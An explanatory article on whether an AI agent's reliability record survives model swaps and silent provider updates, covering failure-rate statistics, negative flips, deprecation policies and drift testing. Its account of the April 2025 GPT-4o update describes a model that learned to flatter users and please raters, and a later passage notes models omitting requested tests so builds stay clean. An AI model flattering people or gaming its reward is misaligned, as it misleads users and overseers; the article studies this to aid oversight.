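# Carrying reliability track records across model updates and version changes

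## What is an AI agent's reliability record a record of?

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act. It reads a task, calls tools such as a database or a payment system, reads the results and continues until the task is done. A reliability record, or track record, is the tally of successes and failures observed for one agent doing one kind of work under known conditions. Organisations use these records to decide how much supervision an agent needs. Earned autonomy is permission to act with less supervision because of a good record. But providers release new models, and the teams that run agents rewrite prompts and add tools, so an agent may have changed since it built the record that justified its autonomy.

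Suppose a company has an agent that pays supplier invoices. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order and prepares the payment, which a clerk must approve before it is sent. The clerk has checked 3,000 payments without finding an error, so management plans to remove the approval step. Before it does, engineers replace the agent's model with a newer one. The new model may well be better, but management's evidence for removing the step comes entirely from payments prepared with the old one.

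### The parts of a configuration

An agent's configuration is everything that shapes its behaviour. It includes the model and the harness (sometimes called a scaffold), which is the code around the model that gives it instructions, manages its context and runs its tools. The context is the text the model receives at each step.

| Part | What it is | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced | One version of a commercial model |
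| Serving settings | How the provider runs the model | A medium level of reasoning effort |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | "Match every invoice to a purchase order" |
| Harness | The code around the model | A loop that retries failed lookups and stops after 20 steps |
| Tools | The actions open to the agent | Invoice reader, order database, bank interface |
| Memory | What the agent keeps between tasks | Notes on suppliers' usual bank details |
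| Permissions | What the agent may do without asking | Prepare any payment, release none |

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses a different scheme, which counts instructions, memory, tools and permissions as components of the harness. Under either scheme, the clerk's approval is part of the configuration, so management would be changing the agent on Friday even if the engineers had not changed the model.

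The parts of an agent other than the model can change its results a lot. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of a set of mobile programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The set had only 50 tasks, so the exact ratio, one success against six, means little. They also cite a benchmark on reproducing published research, where GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for the purpose and 6.7% in a general one.

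The effects of an agent's model and harness don't simply add up. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) crossed four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, collected 52,168 runs, and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed from model to model. A harness that suited the invoice agent's old model may therefore suit the new one less well, even if the new model is stronger in general.

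A model name can be a snapshot, which is tied to one fixed version, or an alias, whose underlying version the provider can change. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, the alias gpt-5.6 routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol. Google changes the model behind its "latest" aliases at every new release, after two weeks' notice by email, so a company that uses one can get a new model without changing anything itself. A snapshot's behaviour can still change slightly. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights behind an existing model ID, but it may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model, which occasionally makes a minor difference to behaviour.

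### What 3,000 clean invoices support

Safety engineers often express reliability as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen task from its normal work. For an agent that processes invoices, chance enters because nobody knows which invoice will arrive next and because the agent may handle the same invoice differently on two attempts. Variation between attempts can be large. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran a coding agent in 432 configurations on four scientific tasks, and about 54% of the variance in its scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

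Estimating a pfd requires a definition of failure. For the invoice agent, a failure should be any wrong payment the agent prepares, even if the clerk catches it. If the company counted only wrong payments that left the bank, the record would measure the agent and the clerk together, and the clerk is about to leave. A pfd also counts a misspelt reference the same as a payment to a fraudster unless the definition separates them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects to average success rates partly for this reason, and it keeps the severity of failures out of its overall reliability score so that an average cannot hide a rare disaster.

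With a definition in hand, the arithmetic is short. If the pfd is $p$, the chance of one success is $1-p$, and the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Take a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and a run of 3,000:

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would complete a run of this length without failures at most about 5% of the time, so the run supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

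The general version is the rule of three: after $n$ tasks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the pfd is about $3/n$. To derive it, set $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and take natural logarithms, which gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, $np \approx 3$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to learn the rule and recounts that the statistician Hanley gave it in a 1983 paper called *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* Surgeons, like the invoice company, are tempted to read "no complications so far" as "safe".

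Even with a perfect score, the agent's pfd could be just under 1 in 1,000, which would mean about three wrong payments in the next 3,000, now with no clerk to catch them. To support "below 1 in 10,000", the company would need about 30,000 clean invoices. "95% confidence" means that an agent with a pfd above the limit would produce such a clean run at most 5% of the time. The probability that the pfd is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe about the agent before the first invoice.

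### The assumptions behind the number

The calculation needs the 3,000 tasks to be representative of the work to come. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, write the pfd as a weighted sum over types of task,

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_i t_i\, q_i$$

where $t_i$ is the share of tasks of type $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance of failing on one of them. Say the invoice agent fails on 1 in 10,000 domestic invoices and on 1 in 20 invoices in a foreign currency. If foreign invoices are 1% of the work, the pfd is about 1 in 1,700. If the company expands abroad and they become 10%, it is about 1 in 200. Nothing in the agent has changed.

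The outcomes must also be independent, meaning that success on one invoice does not change the probability of success on the next. Agents' tasks often come in clusters, which can violate this condition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on 370 coding tasks in which the first estimate of uncertainty was too optimistic because it treated the tasks as independent, although they came from only 46 code repositories. The 3,000 invoices might likewise come from 40 suppliers who each use one template. In the extreme case, where the agent handles each template either always correctly or always wrongly, the company has seen only 40 independent trials, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% on the share of suppliers whose invoices the agent gets wrong.

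Finally, the same failure probability must apply throughout, an assumption the engineers break on Wednesday. If the old agent's pfd is $p_{\text{old}}$ and the new agent's is $p_{\text{new}}$, the probability of the run the clerk observed is $(1-p_{\text{old}})^{3000}$, which does not depend on $p_{\text{new}}$. The existing record would be the same even if the new agent got one invoice in fifty wrong.

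The mistake is easy to make because a dashboard counter keeps counting through an update. After 100 clean invoices with the new model, it would show 3,100 successes in a row and suggest an upper limit on the failure rate of slightly under 1 in 1,000. The new agent's 100 results support a limit of about 3 in 100. Any stronger claim needs an argument connecting $p_{\text{new}}$ to $p_{\text{old}}$.

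### Ariane 5 flight 501

A record can also lose its value when the software stays the same. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off its path about 40 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. Its guidance units measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They ran practically the same software as the units on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a routine that aligned the guidance unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need the routine to run after lift-off. The board presumed that the project kept this feature because changing software that worked well on Ariane 4 seemed unwise. One value in the routine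 depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5. The value grew too large for the software to convert from a 64-bit to a 16-bit number, and the unit shut down. The back-up unit, which ran identical software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

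Ariane 4 succeeded on a flight path where the value could not reach the limit. In the weighted sum, the fatal type of task had a share of zero on Ariane 4, so no number of further Ariane 4 launches would have exposed the fault. The board judged that a ground test with the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed it, but nobody ran one. The specification for the guidance units did not include the new trajectory, and the simulations of the complete flight used a software stand-in for the units, partly because the units had already qualified on their own. The board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

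A reliability record, then, belongs to a system together with its conditions of use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) assigns every reported result for an agent to a combination $S = (M, H, E, U)$ of model, harness, environment, and the user or institution that delegates the work. The Ariane 5 guidance software ran in a new $E$. The invoice company changes $M$ on Wednesday and changes $H$ on Friday by removing the approval step.

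### Three positions on the successor

One option is to reset the record to zero after every change. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems with safety functions, comes close to this. As Salako and colleagues describe it, assessors may count past operation as evidence only if it involved an identical system under identical conditions of use. This rule has a statistical justification, since the old run contains no observations of the new agent. But the clerk would have to approve another 3,000 payments after every change, even a corrected typing error in the system prompt. Salako and colleagues think such a strict rule could reasonably be called "too Draconian". They are most disturbed by the waste of evidence when a system must be extremely reliable, because direct evidence is routinely insufficient in those cases.

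Others would apply the whole record to the new version. Engineers do this when they argue that a system is "proven in use", or that a replacement is "globally at least equivalent" to what it replaces. They take the reliability figure from the old record, but they must separately show that the successor is no worse. Their case is fairly strong when the change removes a known defect, though Salako and colleagues point out that repairs sometimes introduce new faults. It is weaker when it rests only on the successor having come from a better development process, because a process can produce better systems in general and still produce a successor that is worse than its predecessor.

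Much the same applies to a newer model with higher benchmark scores. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Evidence that the new model is more capable is therefore a poor substitute for evidence that the new agent pays invoices at least as reliably as the old one. The finding doesn't show that the invoice agent will get worse, and how often newer models fail at tasks that older ones handled is a separate question.

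The remaining option is to carry the record over at a discount. Salako and colleagues favour this for small changes because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old evidence is "still relevant, but a little less so". It is less clear whether this holds for agents. Replacing an agent's model can change every weight at once, which is hard to call a small change, even if the new model comes from the same provider and behaves similarly on most tasks.

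For the invoice company, the three positions give very different limits on the pfd on Wednesday evening. A reset leaves no limit, while a full carry-over keeps it at 1 in 1,000. If the company counts each old invoice as half a new one, it has the equivalent of 1,500 successes and a limit of 1 in 500. If it counts each as a tenth, the limit is 1 in 100. Statistical methods exist for choosing the fraction, but the company can't choose it from the 3,000 invoices alone. It would have to look at how earlier model replacements turned out, or test the new agent.

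## Do newer models fail at tasks that older ones handled?

Yes, in most published comparisons the newer model has a higher average score but fails some tasks that its predecessor got right. The share of old successes it loses ranges from a few percent to more than half. These comparisons cover replacements that users know about, and unannounced changes to a hosted model raise separate problems.

### Gains and losses behind an average

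A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose a company tests two models on the same 500 tasks and the old one solves 400. The new model solves 35 tasks that the old one failed and fails 20 that the old one solved.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 380 | 20 |
| **Old model wrong** | 35 | 65 |

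The average rises by 3 points, from 80% to 83%, but 4% of all tasks have gone from passing to failing. An average shows only the difference between the gains and the losses, so the same 3 points could come from 15 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 95 positive flips and 80 negative ones.

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on image classifiers, divides the negative flips by all tasks, which gives 4% here. Others divide by the tasks that the old version got right, which gives 20 out of 400, or 5%. The second rate is more useful for an agent with a clean record, because the old version got every task in that record right.

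Some flips happen by chance. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each task and is run twice, it will succeed on the first run and fail on the second for about 9% of tasks (0.9 × 0.1). A comparison based on one run per version would count these as negative flips, even if the model is the same. Telling real losses from this noise takes repeated runs or a significance test.

### Trust built on the old version

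Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older software still works with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to people who rely on an AI system's advice. In its hypothetical example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps following its advice on them even though it has become less reliable for that group.

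To test this, the researchers hired online workers to play a game in which an AI system recommended whether to label an object defective. A player who accepted a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and one who accepted a wrong recommendation lost 16. Players could also work out the right answer themselves, which earned nothing. The system was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects the system got wrong, such as blue squares.

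Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the system's accuracy to 85%. For one group of players, the updated system failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, and these players did better than they would have without the update. For another group, it failed on objects it had previously handled correctly. These players did worse than they would have without the update, because they had to learn again when to trust the system.

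Bansal and colleagues also defined a compatibility score, the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps. It would be 95% in the 500-task example. They then trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and measured the score on data about reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. The retrained classifiers were better on average every time, but they kept only 40% to 76% of the earlier correct predictions. These losses are probably larger than usual, because few real updates replace a version trained on so little data.

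The clerk who checks the invoice agent's payments is in a similar position to the players. After 3,000 clean payments, the clerk may only glance at invoices from familiar suppliers, and a new model could start making errors on those. The players saw the result of every decision immediately, but a clerk who approves a wrong payment may not hear about it for weeks, so relearning could take much longer.

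Developers can reduce the problem in training. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors and found that this often made an update more compatible without losing much accuracy. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models by training a small add-on for the new model that imitates the old model where the new one would go wrong and otherwise follows the new one. It cut negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) continued the work on image classifiers. All of these methods require access to the model's training, so a company that rents a model through a provider's interface can't use them.

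### How many tasks break

The most direct recent measurements come from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), which compared old and new versions of openly available models on six benchmarks. It covered five updates, including Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 had negative flips, meaning questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong.

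| Benchmark | Kind of task | Change in average, in points | Old successes newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP | Short programs | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
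| GPQA | Multiple choice | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |

One of the broken tasks is a word problem about a teacher with 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, where each class has 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered 7,425. Qwen3, the stronger model, answered 2,925, a mistake that a person checking its work might not expect. That figure comes from counting 13 classes a week instead of 33, as if there were only one weekday.

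The highest rates in the table overstate the loss of ability. The models scored little better than guessing on GPQA, so many of the old successes were lucky, and even a good new model would lose some of them. The 55.2% comes from a Mistral model that had solved only 449 of 5,000 problems. The lowest rate is from the comparison most like the invoice agent, because the old model was already good at the job. Qwen2.5 had solved 1,196 school mathematics problems, and Qwen3 failed 31 of them. If a new invoice agent lost the same 2.6% of its predecessor's successes, it would get about 78 of the next 3,000 payments wrong.

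That figure is an illustration, and there are reasons to expect a lower one. Sheng and Lu tested small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The models answered in a single attempt, whereas an agent can look things up and check its work. The study also used only one answer per version, generated by always choosing the most probable next word. This removes the randomness of sampling but doesn't show how close a right answer was to being wrong, or a wrong one to being right.

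The old model's confidence predicts fairly well which tasks an update will break on MMLU-Pro, but not on HumanEval. When one broken and one unbroken task are picked at random, the old model was less confident on the broken one 74% to 84% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 44% to 64% of the time on HumanEval, where chance would give 50%. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of tasks back to the old model, choosing them by how far the two versions disagreed or by the new model's confidence. Only one of the three cases they report produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The other two restored some answers the update had broken but lost about as many that the new model had got right, or slightly more.

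### Changes that a correctness score can miss

Whether a model's output has got worse can depend on what the user needs from it. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) built a tool that compares a current model with a candidate replacement on Python programming. It runs unit tests to see whether the code is correct, checks it for problems such as syntax errors and duplication, and measures its running time and memory use. They applied the tool to nine model versions, using one benchmark of algorithmic puzzles and one of everyday software tasks.

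GPT-4o, though much stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo, regressed by up to 50% on missing imports and declarations, where the code uses something it has not loaded or defined. Code from the cheaper GPT-4o-mini was up to 80% worse in execution time than code from GPT-4o. Additional training on other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%, and merging a coding model with a general-purpose one reduced correctness by up to 18%. Readability and ease of maintenance stayed relatively stable.

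Each "up to" figure is a worst case, and these models are now old. How much a regression matters in practice also depends on the agent. An agent that runs its own code will find a missing import immediately and can add it, but slow code may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, found a less visible change. He asked 12 models to write a priority queue, a data structure that always returns the most urgent item, and to include the tests he supplied in the finished file. In the programming language Rust, the tests were functions in a separate block. Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all wrote working code but left out every test. Opus 4.6 kept all 28, and its code passed them.

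In Python, the tests were doctests, which are small examples with expected results inside a function's description. Claude 3 Haiku kept 100% of them, its successor Haiku 3.5 kept none, and Haiku 4.5 kept 100% again. A team that moved from Claude 3 Haiku to Haiku 3.5 would have received code without its tests. An automated build that runs whatever tests it finds would have reported no failures, so the team's record could have stayed clean despite the missing tests.

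The Haiku result is a clearer case of regression than the Opus one, where the newest model improved. The evidence on the older Opus models is also thin because it comes from one run of each, and a single run can be misleading. In Jacopin's study, Mistral Medium kept all the tests in each of 50 runs of the main experiment but dropped all of them in the single-run comparison, which used a slightly different set. The study covers only one programming task, but it shows that models can differ sharply in a habit a team depends on, even when all of them can write the code.

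### Agents across model releases

We can learn little about agents from benchmarks of single answers, because agents have many more opportunities to go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues publish newer results from their agent tests in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The tracker covers 15 agents on two benchmarks: τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that often require web browsing. Its twelve measures include whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, copes with reworded instructions, and succeeds about as often as its confidence implies.

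The latest additions, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were all noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability improved much less. Reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, while on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common safety violation.

"No more reliable" does not mean that the new models fail at tasks the old ones could do. The consistency measure shows why. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of repeated runs in which an agent solves a task, its consistency on that task is

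$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task gets a consistency score of 1. If an old agent fails a task in all five runs and the new one solves it in four, consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, even though the new agent is better at the task. The score also falls to 0.36 if the old agent solved the task in all five runs and the new one solves it in four, but here the new agent is unreliable at a task the old one handled. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the two agents task by task.

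The Princeton team also had to correct its own measurements. An earlier formula gave a consistency of zero to every task with mixed results. The GAIA harness let agents reach the correct answers in several ways, and a missing software package made them fail every task with an Excel file. The general trend remained after these corrections. Still, when a company tests an old and a new model in a faulty harness, the results may reflect the harness's faults rather than the models' reliability.

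### Model swaps in companies

There is less evidence from working applications. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the technology publication VentureBeat of people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. Of all respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it.

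Among those whose companies had made such a swap, 55% judged the new model at least as good as its predecessor. The remaining 45% said either that performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that the company returned to the original model. That share was about the same in September. Seventy percent said the swap took at least a few weeks of additional engineering, and 36% said it took over a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.

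The October sample was probably small. VentureBeat's June survey in the same series had 101 respondents, according to its *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, and Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) counts 162 enterprises that named a main platform in the August survey. If October's survey was of similar size, about 50 to 75 people answered the questions about swaps, and the 45% has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points either way. VentureBeat described the June samples as self-selected, and the margin of error doesn't account for self-selection. People who have struggled with a swap may be keener to answer questions about it.

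The 45% also does not measure how often newer models turn out worse. VentureBeat did not ask why companies had swapped or whether the new model was cheaper, so some may have knowingly chosen a weaker one. Some may have returned to the old model for reasons other than performance. Respondents also gave their overall impression, so a company could truthfully report that the new model was at least as good even if it failed at some tasks the old one had handled.

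The interviews offer a plausible reason for the trouble, which is that a model can be better in general and still do worse in an application full of adjustments for its predecessor. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and then "a new model just maybe acts differently". PayPal found that when it trained a model further on its own examples, it had to repeat that work for every replacement. Reworking the application for the new model may recover the lost performance, but it also changes the configuration a second time.

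### Little to gain and much to lose

For an agent that fails often, this evidence mostly favours upgrading. In the 500-task example, the old model failed 100 tasks. The new model completes 35 of those but fails 20 that the old one handled, which is a worthwhile trade if all failures are equally harmful. Negative flips then arguably deserve no special attention, because only the total number of failures matters to the company. That argument is weaker where people or software have adapted to the old failures, as the players had in Bansal and colleagues' game.

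When a company's agent hardly ever fails, a higher average on a benchmark where models still fail a fifth of the tasks is also almost no help in predicting whether a new model will make more or fewer errors. The old invoice agent's failure rate was probably below 1 in 1,000, so even a perfect successor would prevent at most about three wrong payments in the next 3,000 invoices. A successor that failed on only 0.5% of the invoices its predecessor handled correctly would cause about 15.

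The losses might well be smaller than 0.5%. Matching an invoice to a purchase order is routine work, and a new model that is much more capable than the task requires may still handle every invoice the old one did. But the published flip rates come from tasks where failures are common, and none is precise enough to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. The new agent's failure rate on invoices would set an upper limit on the losses, because every newly broken invoice is also a failure.

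## Can a hosted model change without its users knowing?

Yes. Most agents call a model that runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can change the model's behavior without changing its name. A silent update is a change to a system in use that nobody tells its users about. In the invoice example, the engineers know that they replaced the model on Wednesday, but after a silent update they would have no reason to start a new count.

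### What can change behind a model's name

In the simplest case, the provider points an alias at a newer version. Providers can also redirect the name of a model they have withdrawn. In September 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced that requests for its V4 Pro model would go to the smaller and cheaper V4.1 Flash (The AI Downside, *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash*, 2026). A customer who missed the announcement would see a lower bill but no error message.

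A provider can also retrain a model and keep its name. This usually means new post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model answers after it has learned from a large body of text. Routing software, which decides where each request goes, may send some requests to a different model or a badly configured server. Quantisation, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with less precision, alters its answers. Changing the servers' chips or software can also alter them, because different chips and software round numbers differently.

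A hosted model's behavior can also change when someone edits its system prompt, the instructions hidden from users. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. When a company rents a whole agent, the vendor can also change the harness, the software around the model. Three product changes made Claude Code worse in 2026, although according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API (the interface through which software calls the model) was unaffected.

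### What providers promise

A company can avoid repointed aliases by using a snapshot, but only until the provider retires that snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster retirement. Preview models may get only about two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and lists the earliest possible retirement date for each current one, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5.

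| Snapshot | Notice | Shutdown | Length of notice | Age at shutdown, from the date in its name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |
| claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 2 months | Almost 15 months |

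The notice for GPT-4.1 is shorter than the six months OpenAI promises for generally available models, and OpenAI's list doesn't include a reason. Even when a provider gives the notice it promised, that period can be shorter than the time needed to build a record. If the invoice company handles 50 invoices each working day, its 3,000 clean payments took 12 weeks. In 60 calendar days it would process about 2,100, so it couldn't build an equally long record with a successor before losing access to the old model.

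Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. This is inconvenient, but it protects the track record better than DeepSeek's redirection because a failed request shows users that the model is gone.

These promises are about how long a model stays available, not whether it stays the same. Anthropic promises to leave a model's weights alone, but that promise doesn't cover the software around them. It also defines a "legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates, which implies that active models can still receive some.

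### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o, and it finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the new version got through the company's checks.

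OpenAI post-trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

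Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The results were generally good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it, but the tests relied partly on the same thumbs ratings used in training, so they were unlikely to expose a model that had learned to please its raters.

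Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and its favourable numbers. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the update, and its release notes gave too little detail about what was different. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In about five days, OpenAI had moved people using "GPT-4o" from one version to another, then to that version with a different system prompt, and then back to an earlier version.

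The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release and to announce even subtle updates. The April update was also the kind of silent change that users are most likely to notice, because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and the flattery showed in ordinary conversation. Far fewer people would notice a change that made an agent slightly worse at reading foreign invoices.

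### Faults in Anthropic's servers

A few months later, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse, though the company had not intended to change them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the models.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again. Such failures cluster, which violates the rule of three's assumption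 that outcomes are independent.

A second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should have been very rare. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors.

The third fault was in how the servers choose the next token. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to first pick out the most probable candidates, and for some server workloads this method dropped the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until August 2025, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

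Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, described the misrouting on 9 September, more than a month after the fault began.

The misrouting rate also varied by hosting platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two companies using the same model at the same time could therefore have had quite different records.

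### A changed habit or a lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that the model had deteriorated.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer. Chen and colleagues then added non-prime numbers. Accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. The June version was also less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step, and they attributed the drop partly to this change.

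The study is weak evidence of silent updates because, as Chauvin and colleagues note, it compared versions that were openly different. But it did find another change that could break an agent. The June version more often added formatting marks around its code, so software that tried to run the answer exactly as written would have failed.

### Why a daily test misses a small decline

The obvious precaution is to give the model the same test every day. Suppose a company runs 100 fixed tasks and the model has a 90% chance of passing each one. The standard error, which measures how far a day's score typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

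$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points. If a silent update lowers the true rate to 85%, the drop is less than two standard errors. An alarm set to sound whenever the score is below 84% would catch the decline on only about one day in three, and it would sound on about 2% of days with no change at all.

If the company ran each of the 100 tasks ten times a day, the standard error would fall to about 1 point and a 5-point drop would stand out. Adding up ten days of results would have the same effect but could be too slow, since OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o in less than ten days. The 3-point standard error with 100 runs is also the worst case for a 90% pass rate. If the model always passed the same 90 tasks and always failed the other 10, the score would not vary, and a single newly failed task would be informative. Comparing results task by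 task is therefore better than watching the average.

Even daily testing isn't enough to reliably detect a change in an agent that rarely fails. If the invoice agent's failure rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, a daily test of 100 invoices would still find no failures about 61% of the time, compared with 90% before.

### Testing for any change

Finding out whether a model's answers have changed takes far less data than finding out whether they have got worse. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a two-sample test. The user collects answers to the same prompts from a reference and from the API, then checks whether both sets could plausibly come from the same source. The reference can be a copy of the model that the user runs or the same API at an earlier date.

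Their preferred test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Let $K$ be the average count for a pair of answers to the same prompt. The distance between the old answers and the new ones is

$$D = K_{\text{old,old}} + K_{\text{new,new}} - 2K_{\text{old,new}}$$

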